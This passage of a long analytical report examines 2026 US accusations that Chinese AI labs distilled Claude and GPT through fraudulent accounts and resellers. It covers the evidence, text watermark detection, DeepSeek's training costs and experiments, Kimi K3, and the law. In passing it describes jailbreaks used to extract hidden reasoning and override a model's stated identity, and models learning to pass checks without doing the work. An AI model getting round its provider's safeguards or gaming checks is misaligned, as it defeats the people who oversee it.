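MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the February total. DeepSeek, which American officials had talked about most, ran by far the smallest campaign. That campaign would have cost about $4,500, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens.

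The content of DeepSeek's requests is stronger evidence than their number. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces chain-of-thought training data. Others asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. That is plausible, although any company running a chatbot in China has to deal with censorship and might want the same text.

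Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns "with high confidence". Its methods included matching internet addresses and examining request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. If the metadata led to named researchers and senior staff, it is good evidence of who was involved. An employee using Claude privately through a reseller would hardly generate millions of exchanges across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

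The evidence is weak in that the public has to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic said it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence, with no logs or account records, and the one sample prompt is an approximation. There are good reasons to withhold the records, which could expose other customers' data and help distillers avoid detection. Anthropic did share technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so some people outside the company may have been able to check parts of its account.

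Anthropic has not published its rule for deciding which exchanges to count, which would be particularly useful to know. It found one network reselling access that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A count of all traffic through such accounts would include a lot of ordinary use. Anthropic says it looks for the same kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts, which suggests a narrower count.

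The case against Alibaba is weaker. Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April to 5 June 2026, an average of 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. It blamed operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI lab, a looser phrase than it had used in February, and Freifeld's report does not explain how Anthropic made the connection. The September advisory does not confirm this campaign either, because the agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling American models in late 2025, several months earlier.

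For StepFun and Z.AI, the advisory appears to be the only detailed public accusation.

### What resellers do to the evidence

The gray market makes it harder to trace a misused account to a company. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a supply chain of people who register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers, forge identity documents and take payment in Chinese currency systems. If a provider checks customers in person, agents recruit real people in low-income countries to pass the check. The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so Anthropic needs evidence beyond a fraudulent account, such as the metadata, to show that a particular company was behind it.

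A rate of 26 exchanges a day is hard to interpret, because it could easily come from a programmer but could also come from a distiller who had spread a large job over thousands of accounts to look like a programmer.

Uren reports that resellers also sell logs of their customers' requests and answers to Chinese model makers. A company could therefore train on millions of Claude's answers without sending Claude a request, and Anthropic's records would lead to the reseller's customers instead. Some resellers charge for a frontier model but secretly pass the requests to a cheaper one, so the logs may not contain the frontier model's answers that the buyer paid for.

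### The accusers' interests

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Chinese developers give away many of their models or sell access cheaply, while the American companies have to recover billions of dollars of investment from paying customers.

Anthropic also had a political interest in the February disclosure. It has consistently supported export controls on chips, and it argued that people were wrong to see Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on Claude and other American models. In June it asked Congress to penalize the Chinese labs. Investors were then expecting it to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, how the accusation would affect the offering. Ritter thought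 it could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt that it could protect its lead, and he expected the doubt to matter more. So Anthropic had reasons to keep quiet as well as to exaggerate.

These interests matter most for the judgments Anthropic and OpenAI had to make about which exchanges to count as distillation, what the sender wanted, and how much a rival gained. They give little reason to doubt that people misused accounts on a large scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, and all three reported attempts at distillation in February. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, they did not begin sharing intelligence about it through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, until around early April, so the February reports were at least partly independent.

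### Chinese papers and patents

The people who did the training describe it in research papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and published its findings on 17 November 2026. AsiaOne carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation in China had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it, and specialist workers were preparing the training material.

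The papers describe exactly how researchers used American models to train others. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such work.

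A paper from April 2025 is more important for the dispute because researchers at Alibaba, one of the six accused companies, wrote it. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. But they did so openly, and with older models than those in the September advisory, which accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude models and GPT-5. The paper also doesn't establish that Alibaba used the same data in the Qwen models it released to the public.

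A collection like this proves that people distill American models and shows how. It can't show what share of Chinese developers do so unless the rule for choosing the documents is known. The government papers in the collection encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distill American models.

Reuters had published an earlier review on 1 August, covering more than 80 papers and patents by military-linked researchers. It built on the work of Sunny Cheung at the Jamestown Foundation, who had analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries the review, reports that researchers in military unit 96941 wanted a model that could summarize sensitive source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material.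 They had GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate data for a program that classifies social media posts.

Cheung describes another case, in which researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They used OpenAI's InstructGPT to generate eight responses to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and reported that their own model had improved greatly.

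These cases are good evidence that military-linked researchers have trained models on American output. The American models were old or small, which Cheung attributes partly to a delay of one to two years between experiment and publication. Cheung therefore treats the papers as a lower limit on what Chinese institutions can do. That is reasonable, but the papers don't show how much more those institutions are doing.

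Not all of the military papers are about American models. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences did much the same for target recognition at sea. Reuters doesn't name an American model as the teacher model in either case. Cheung acknowledges that most of the research on surveillance and policing seems to distill Chinese models.

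Cheung's article also misdescribes one paper as an attempt to avoid detection in distillation attacks. The paper's title and his own endnote show that it concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a model together. The researchers used distillation to help a participant sabotage the shared model unnoticed, not to copy Claude or GPT. Three of the endnotes also seem to be in the wrong order. For example, the endnote for a claim about removing watermarks cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware. Reuters' verification makes it likely that the papers exist and contain roughly what he reports.

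The military papers say little about the accusations against the six companies. They bear on who else distills American models, and for what purpose.

### Watermarks, and models that call themselves Claude

Scott Bessent claimed in a television interview on 21 July that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models". The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* quotes him.

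A watermark in text is a statistical pattern. In a common design, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to mark half the vocabulary as preferred at each step, and makes the preferred tokens slightly more probable. A reader notices nothing, but somebody with the key can count. Ordinary text should contain about 50% preferred tokens. If a text of n tokens contains g preferred ones, the strength of the evidence is roughly

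z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

and a z above 4 almost never occurs by chance. Cheung cites research showing that a student trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the pattern. Suppose the student chooses preferred tokens 51% of the time. In 1,000 tokens the excess is invisible (z is about 0.6), but in 100,000 tokens z is about 6.3, which is close to conclusive.

A result like that would be much better evidence of training than anything the American companies have published. It would still not show who collected the text, because watermarked answers also circulate on the web. The test also works only if the provider watermarked its text, and Bessent did not say which American companies had. *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft* notes that he named no Chinese company either and gave no technical evidence. As it stands, nobody outside the government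 can check his claim.

Bessent may have been using the word "watermark" loosely. Cheung sees support for him in a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though its evidence doesn't involve watermarks. The team used jailbreaks to get past what Chinese models had learned about their own identity, then asked them who they were. Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. The team also ranked models by how strongly it suspected distillation, and both came at or near the top, along with GLM-4-Plus from the company now called Z.AI.

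A model's claim to be ChatGPT is also weak evidence of distillation. A model's answer to "Who are you?" depends on its training text, and since late 2022 people have posted many conversations online in which the answer is "I am ChatGPT". A developer who trains on web pages will collect many of these by accident, which is consistent with DeepSeek's explanation that V3's data came from web crawling. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to give its own name, but a jailbreak can override this. The answer then reflects the training data, but does not show whether the developer queried ChatGPT, bought a reseller's logs, downloaded a public dataset or crawled the web.

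The test also misses careful distillers, who can easily delete the answers that contain the word "Claude" before training on the rest, so a model that gets its own name right may still have been distilled.

A model that calls itself Claude is somewhat more suspicious than one that calls itself ChatGPT, because much more ChatGPT text has circulated on the web. In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign of training on Anthropic's data. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot. The two observations are consistent, but the case against Moonshot depends mostly on Anthropic's records.

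### From collected text to a released model

The public evidence is weakest on whether the text went into particular products. It is probably strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. A company that collects millions of coding exchanges and then releases a coding model has very likely used at least some of them. But this is an inference from timing, and it doesn't show how much of the text survived filtering.

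The charge that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable is more specific but has less public support. Asia Times quotes Michael Kratsios as saying that the government had "information" about it, and that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. He did not publish the information. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot released the model's weights and code but not its datasets, so outsiders can't look for Fable's answers in K3's training data.

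The dates make the charge harder to assess. Anthropic switched off Fable for all customers after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, and announced on 30 June that access would return. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, it must have collected them either before the shutdown or in about two weeks at the start of July. The later period would have left very little time for training, but developers can add such data in the last stage, so the charge is possible. The government has not said when the collection took place.

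Anthropic could test fairly directly whether K3 was trained on Fable's answers, because K3's weights are public. It could calculate how probable K3 makes the answers Fable gave to the suspected accounts, and do the same for comparable answers Fable gave to other customers. If the first set is clearly more probable, K3 was probably trained on it. The public case against K3 includes no such result.

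Informed people have differed on whether recent Chinese models were distilled from American ones. The review *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* called K3 "somewhat distilled" soon after its release, while warning that its capabilities were more uncertain than usual. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who had strong commercial reasons to agree with the government, said in the same week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

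### What the accused companies have said

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, and in late April The Next Web reported that DeepSeek had still not responded publicly. DeepSeek's earlier statement about web data concerned V3 and did not address the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld about Anthropic's letter, and did not answer Reuters in November about its researchers' paper. MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI do not seem to have replied publicly in any detail. This silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say little.

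Moonshot is the exception. Its head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied on 21 July that the company had built K3 by distilling other models, a day before Kratsios named Fable. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected the charge as well. Huang credited three inventions, which Asia Times lists as a new attention method for long texts, a technique called Attention Residuals, and Moon Clip. Asia Times describes Moon Clip as a filter that keeps out text from other companies' models, which would directly contradict the charge. But Huang said that it doubled training efficiency, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes MuonClip as an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. If Huang meant MuonClip, all three inventions concern how K3 works and how Moonshot trained it, and a company could use all three while training on text from Claude.

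## How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

A company that has collected millions of Claude's answers may have gained a great deal from them or very little. To find out, it would have to train the same model twice, once with those answers and once without, and compare the results. None of the six accused companies has published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect. It consists mostly of training costs and experiments on smaller models and, since November 2026, also includes reports of what happened when American models' output became harder to get.

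### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The dispute over costs began in December 2024, when the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Many people took this to mean that DeepSeek had nearly matched the best American models for a few million dollars. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

DeepSeek got the figure by counting the hours for which it used Nvidia H800 chips and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour:

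| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training turns that model into a useful assistant, with methods that include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers.

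The breakdown has no line for data, whether bought, written by people or distilled. So the agencies are right that $5.6 million is not what it cost to develop V3, but DeepSeek had not said it was. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* made the same point much earlier, in March 2025, warning that the true cost could be far higher. It cited the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, who estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

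The omitted cost of data was probably small by comparison. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's answers. At that price, DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens to double the $5.6 million. V3's fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples, so this would be more than 370,000 tokens, or about three novels, for each example. Developers discard much of the text they collect, but they are unlikely to discard that much. As SecureWorld points out, the agencies use DeepSeek's self-reported numbers against it and present no independent accounting.

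But a few thousand dollars' worth of the right answers could make a large difference to the product if they were used in post-training. That stage took only 0.2% of the chip time used to train V3, yet without it V3 would have been a program that continues text and a poor assistant.

### Why the effect could be large

The agencies claim that companies distilling on this scale "see significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training. They do not say how large either reduction is.

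Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average since 2023. The Brookings Institution, which the article also cites, thinks large-scale distillation may partly explain the small gap.

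Distillation is one possible explanation for why a fivefold gap in computing power coincides with only a seven-month gap in capability, but there are others. National totals are a poor guide to how much computing power any one company puts into its best model, and Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. They can also read American papers, and it is cheaper to repeat an approach that someone else has shown to work than to discover it.

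Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says distillation should help because good training text takes a lot of computing to produce. His team spent millions of chip-hours on it, using a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. A company that cannot buy enough chips can buy text from an American model instead, which has much the same effect as owning more chips. Getting around an API ban is also far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

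Lambert made this argument in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in February 2026, where he also estimated how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained. If each exchange with Claude was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, especially because Claude was then the best model at working as an agent. At $15 per million tokens, the text would have cost $2 million to $6 million, which is cheap for a company training frontier models.

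In the same post, Lambert did not consider distillation crucial to what the Chinese companies could achieve in post-training, and he warned that quantity is a crude measure of its effect. Researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher's answers made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Working out which text helps is a research problem, and he expected that Chinese companies had become very good at it.

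### Why it could be small

Bahrad Sokhansanj, the legal scholar, uses DeepSeek to question how much distillation contributes to a model's quality. Anthropic counted only 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, a small fraction of its counts for Moonshot and MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the most powerful in China. If distillation made a model good, one would expect DeepSeek to rank lower. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek may have done only what Musk said every AI company does. He also asks whether distillation advances models near the frontier or mainly helps small ones, and whether some of the traffic served only to check how well a model was performing.

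He concludes only that nobody knows how large the effect is. He wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study the question before Congress passes strong new restrictions. It could test, for example, whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, and whether a developer could get the same improvement from open-weight models that anyone can already download.

The comparison between companies is weaker than it looks because Anthropic counted only the requests to Claude that it detected. OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek without publishing a number, and the agencies list twelve American models in DeepSeek's case. DeepSeek could also have used logs from resellers. The 150,000 exchanges are good evidence that DeepSeek owed little to Claude in the period Anthropic examined, but they don't show how much it owed to GPT in 2024. Lambert agrees with Sokhansanj on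 the narrower point about Claude. He called 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantial experiment, probably the work of a small team, and predicted a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text is useful mainly as a "cold start" for training. The student first learns from the teacher's examples roughly what good reasoning looks like. It then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass its tests. Text from another model is of little use at this stage because the student has to learn from its own attempts. The essay attributes most of the improvement to this second stage.

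Reinforcement learning can start only if the student sometimes succeeds, and the teacher's examples help with this. But a developer can also have the student try each problem many times and train it on the rare correct attempts, which takes more computing but no teacher. According to the essay, the harder problems are building a wide enough range of practice tasks and stopping the model from finding ways to pass the checks without doing the work. A developer has to solve these itself, however much of Claude's text it has.

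The essay also compares distillation with the American practice of paying firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts to do this, but so far they have preferred to get the text from models, which are faster and much cheaper. If that is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese companies' costs and slow them down, but they would not permanently lose any ability. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects a "temporary setback", which would be worse for independent companies such as Moonshot than for technology giants with plenty of their own data.

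The Zyphra developer and Lambert both work on open models and distill other models, so they have an interest in people not treating the practice as theft. Unlike most people on the other side of the argument, they also know from experience how distillation works.

Even the White House conceded part of this case. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) paraphrases Kratsios's April memo as saying that foreign developers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models and end up with similar products that they sell for less. By this account, a model distilled from Claude would fall short of Claude, but it could still owe most of its ability to distillation.

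### What students gain in experiments

DeepSeek ran the most useful experiments on this question itself. Its R1 paper of January 2025 compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high school students:

| Model | Training | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base plus reinforcement learning | 71.0% |
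| R1 | V3-Base plus example answers and reinforcement learning | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 28.9% |

The mid-sized Qwen model scored 25 points more after distillation, using about 800,000 examples that were mostly worked solutions, than after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. But V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, improved by 55 points with reinforcement learning alone. Large models, which include all the flagship models in the dispute, can apparently develop good reasoning without worked examples if they have learned a lot in pretraining, while small models benefit much more from such examples.

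The table also gives a rough limit on how much R1 could have gained from directly copying American reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any worked examples after pretraining. It gave R1 a few thousand at the start of that stage, some of them produced by prompting models it did not name. R1 scored nine points higher. Even if all the examples had come from OpenAI and accounted for the whole difference, R1 would have reached about 71% on this test without them. But R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read, so the examples mattered more to R1's usability as a product than to its score.

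This argument has a gap, because DeepSeek trained V3-Base on web pages and has acknowledged that some of them contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore started from a model already trained on some American output, and nobody has measured how much this helped. The Zyphra essay raises a similar doubt about a Microsoft model trained to develop reasoning from scratch, since worked reasoning from other models is now common online.

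A large model can also gain from a teacher, though less dramatically. According to DeepSeek's V3 report, training the company's previous model, V2.5, on reasoning from an early version of R1 raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2%, and on a programming test from 31.1% to 37.4%. This distillation was permitted because both models belonged to DeepSeek, but an American teacher of similar quality could presumably have produced the same gains.

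How much text a student model needs depends on how well the developer chooses it. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini, then picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these for 26 minutes, using 16 chips. The model had solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 before this training, and it solved 15 afterwards. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples instead raised the score to 11, and training on all 59,000 raised it to 16. The 1,000 selected examples therefore gave nearly all the benefit of the full set, which suggests that the student already knew the mathematics and mainly learned to reason at length before answering.

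This makes request counts an even poorer measure of benefit. Judging by this experiment, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be plenty to teach a model a new way of working, and most of MiniMax's 13 million might have added little. But returns may diminish later for agents, which are harder to train than contest solvers because every kind of tool and task needs its own examples.

The teacher doesn't have to be American. The s1 team later replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's on the same 1,000 questions and got a better student. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a thousand experiments on how to build such datasets. Alibaba's QwQ-32B proved a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Training on QwQ's answers to 1.2 million prompts brought a model of only 7 billion parameters to 53% on the 2025 AIME. So by mid-2025 developers could get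 excellent training data for mathematical reasoning from open Chinese models, without breaking anyone's terms of use. Distilling Claude or GPT would be worth the trouble mainly where those models were still clearly ahead.

One result suggests a larger role for distillation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. A distilled model, by contrast, solved problems that its base model failed on every attempt. If this also holds for the largest models, the "cold start" matters more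 than its name suggests, because it adds abilities that later training can only make more reliable. But the study used fairly small models and far less reinforcement learning than the big companies now do.

Older studies were more pessimistic about distillation. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, and found that people liked the results but the models improved little on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used short answers and weak base models. Training on worked reasoning later brought larger gains in mathematics and programming. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning on a teacher's text used to account for most of the improvement in post-training, but that its share is shrinking because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He expects distillation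 to remain most useful when a model enters a field where the American companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 seems to be a good test because it is very capable and the US government has said which model it was distilled from. When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, it said the model performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) called Fable 5 the most advanced model widely available at the time. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 came within three points of Fable on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, at a much lower cost per task.

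The dates make it unlikely that K3 owed this to Fable. Anthropic probably launched Fable only shortly before switching it off in June, because the AINews newsletter's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* covered the launch at about that time. Customers got it back about two weeks before Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Fable also had measures against distillation from the beginning.

Fine-tuning is quick. At the rate given in DeepSeek's report, V3's entire post-training would have taken about two and a half hours on its 2,048 chips. Moonshot could have fine-tuned even a much larger model on a batch of Fable's answers in early July, but it could hardly have repeated the long reinforcement learning that normally follows. Lambert concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. He also rejects the idea that Moonshot used Fable to grade K3's attempts during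 reinforcement learning, because the cost would have been too high and the benefit too small.

Moonshot could still have taken "significant" data from Fable, as the government alleges, even if K3 would be nearly as good without it.

Older Claude models are a better candidate. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic had reported 3.4 million exchanges in February. According to The AI Daily Brief, K3 once answered that it was Claude when a user asked about the weather in New York. Lambert attributes such slips to early fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning, which would fit, although text from the web can also produce them.

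At Lambert's upper figure of 25,000 tokens per exchange, 23 million exchanges would contain 575 billion tokens. That is a huge amount for post-training, but under 4% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pretrained the smaller Kimi K2. The rest of K3 had to come from somewhere else. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), Moonshot's announcement page, describes a model of about 3 trillion parameters built on two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Claude's answers contain no information about how to design these components or keep training stable at that size. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development.

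Many researchers took K3 as a sign of Moonshot's own ability. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to its technical innovations and to the lack of evidence for the American charge. The innovations are evidence of ability, but they don't rule out distillation, because a company can design a new architecture and still use Claude's outputs to train its model to write software. Three days after K3 came out, Alibaba previewed a Qwen model that it said was second only to Fable, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had led the open-weight models the month before. Three Chinese companies reaching a similar level within weeks suggests a common cause, which could be shared research and open weights, or distillation from the same American models.

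### The delayed models

OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill, and Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that this had slowed two Chinese companies. This is the closest thing to an experiment on how much Chinese models owe to distillation. The report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on anonymous sources.

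Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One person said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.AI then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said that new American restrictions on computing in overseas data centers could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

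The two causes apply to different parts of the delay. The computing rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain why a model due that month was still in training. It could cause a further delay, from December into 2027, but that had not happened when Reuters published. The safeguards may explain the earlier delay of about a month, from the original date to the end of the year, but the source blamed them for only part of it. Ordinary engineering trouble could account for the rest, as could older chip restrictions, since the Commerce Department had put Z.AI on its export blacklist in January 2025.

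One anonymous person close to Z.AI partly blames safeguards for a delay of a few weeks. That is weak evidence of how large the effect is, but better evidence that there is one. Safeguards against distillation can only delay a company that was trying to distill, so this person has in effect confirmed that Z.AI was trying, and that it needed the text enough for the loss to matter. Z.AI kept releasing models in the meantime, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

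The report separates the effects of safeguards and chip access more clearly for Moonshot. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work, without saying by how much, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4's release around mid-2027. This much-quoted estimate concerns only chips. Moonshot has more to lose than Z.AI because it rents its computing abroad, while Z.AI has partly switched on a data center that runs on Chinese chips.

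At face value, losing overseas chips would delay Moonshot by six months or more, while the safeguards delayed Z.AI by weeks. This fits the view that distillation helps but computing power matters more. However, this compares a forecast for a complete loss of computing power with the effects of a partial loss of text from American models. Moonshot could still turn to two other American companies. Neither company has had to work entirely without American output, so the November report can't show how they would manage.

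### Can a country that distills get ahead?

Bessent has argued that a country that distills can "never get ahead". He is right in the sense that a company that only copied existing models would always be behind the newest one.

But a student model can outperform its teacher. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was at one point better than the larger Opus, and he believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well. In mathematics and programming, a developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers, making the training set more accurate than the teacher. It can also combine the strengths of several teachers, which the agencies say the Chinese companies try to do. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever works, whether or not any teacher would have produced it.

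The better reasons to doubt that China will take the lead soon have little to do with distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with less computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with more. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of it, developed modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. On this view, China is behind because it has fewer chips and finds it harder to keep its researchers, and distillation helps it stay close despite these disadvantages.

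Bessent's claim also complicates the government's case. If distillation could never put China ahead, it would threaten the profits of American AI companies much more than the "U.S. technological leadership" that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say is at stake. The agencies could answer that a rival that is a few months behind and sells similar models for far less is enough of a threat.

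## Is distilling a rival's model theft under the law?

American officials often call distillation theft. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*, described the September advisory as accusing Chinese companies of copying American labs' intellectual property. A House bill against the practice has "theft" in its title.

No American statute specifically covers distillation, so a company or prosecutor would have to rely on the laws on contracts, copyright, trade secrets, hacking or fraud. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor or company, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, appears to have brought such a case against a Chinese developer. No American court is known to have ruled on whether training on a rival model's answers is illegal. The rest of this section is therefore mostly a prediction of how courts would rule.

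### Two customers

In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which discusses distillation in general, the legal scholar Jyh-An Lee writes that the legal stakes "turn on how the teacher model was accessed" and on the limits that contracts and statutes place on that access.

Suppose two companies train competing chatbots on Claude's answers. One buys API access under its own name, gives accurate details and pays the bill. The other opens accounts under false names, replaces any that Anthropic bans, and uses jailbreaks to extract reasoning that Anthropic hides.

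| Claim | Named customer | Disguised customer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Probably, though a court might refuse to enforce the ban on training | Yes, but collecting damages in China would be hard |
| Copyright | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Trade secrets | Very unlikely | Possible for hidden reasoning, but untested |
| Computer fraud | No | Likely if it came back after a ban |
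| Wire fraud | Unlikely | Plausible, but untested |

The September advisory mostly alleges conduct like that of the disguised customer. Anthropic does not sell Claude to Chinese companies, so a Chinese company could hardly be the named customer in Anthropic's case.

### Breach of contract

A company that sues for breach of contract in California must show that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the customer broke a term, and that the breach harmed it. California law governs Anthropic's commercial terms for customers outside Europe, according to Variant's *License to Distill*, a detailed analysis of the claims Anthropic could bring. Variant is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the power of a few large labs, so it has an interest in finding it lawful.

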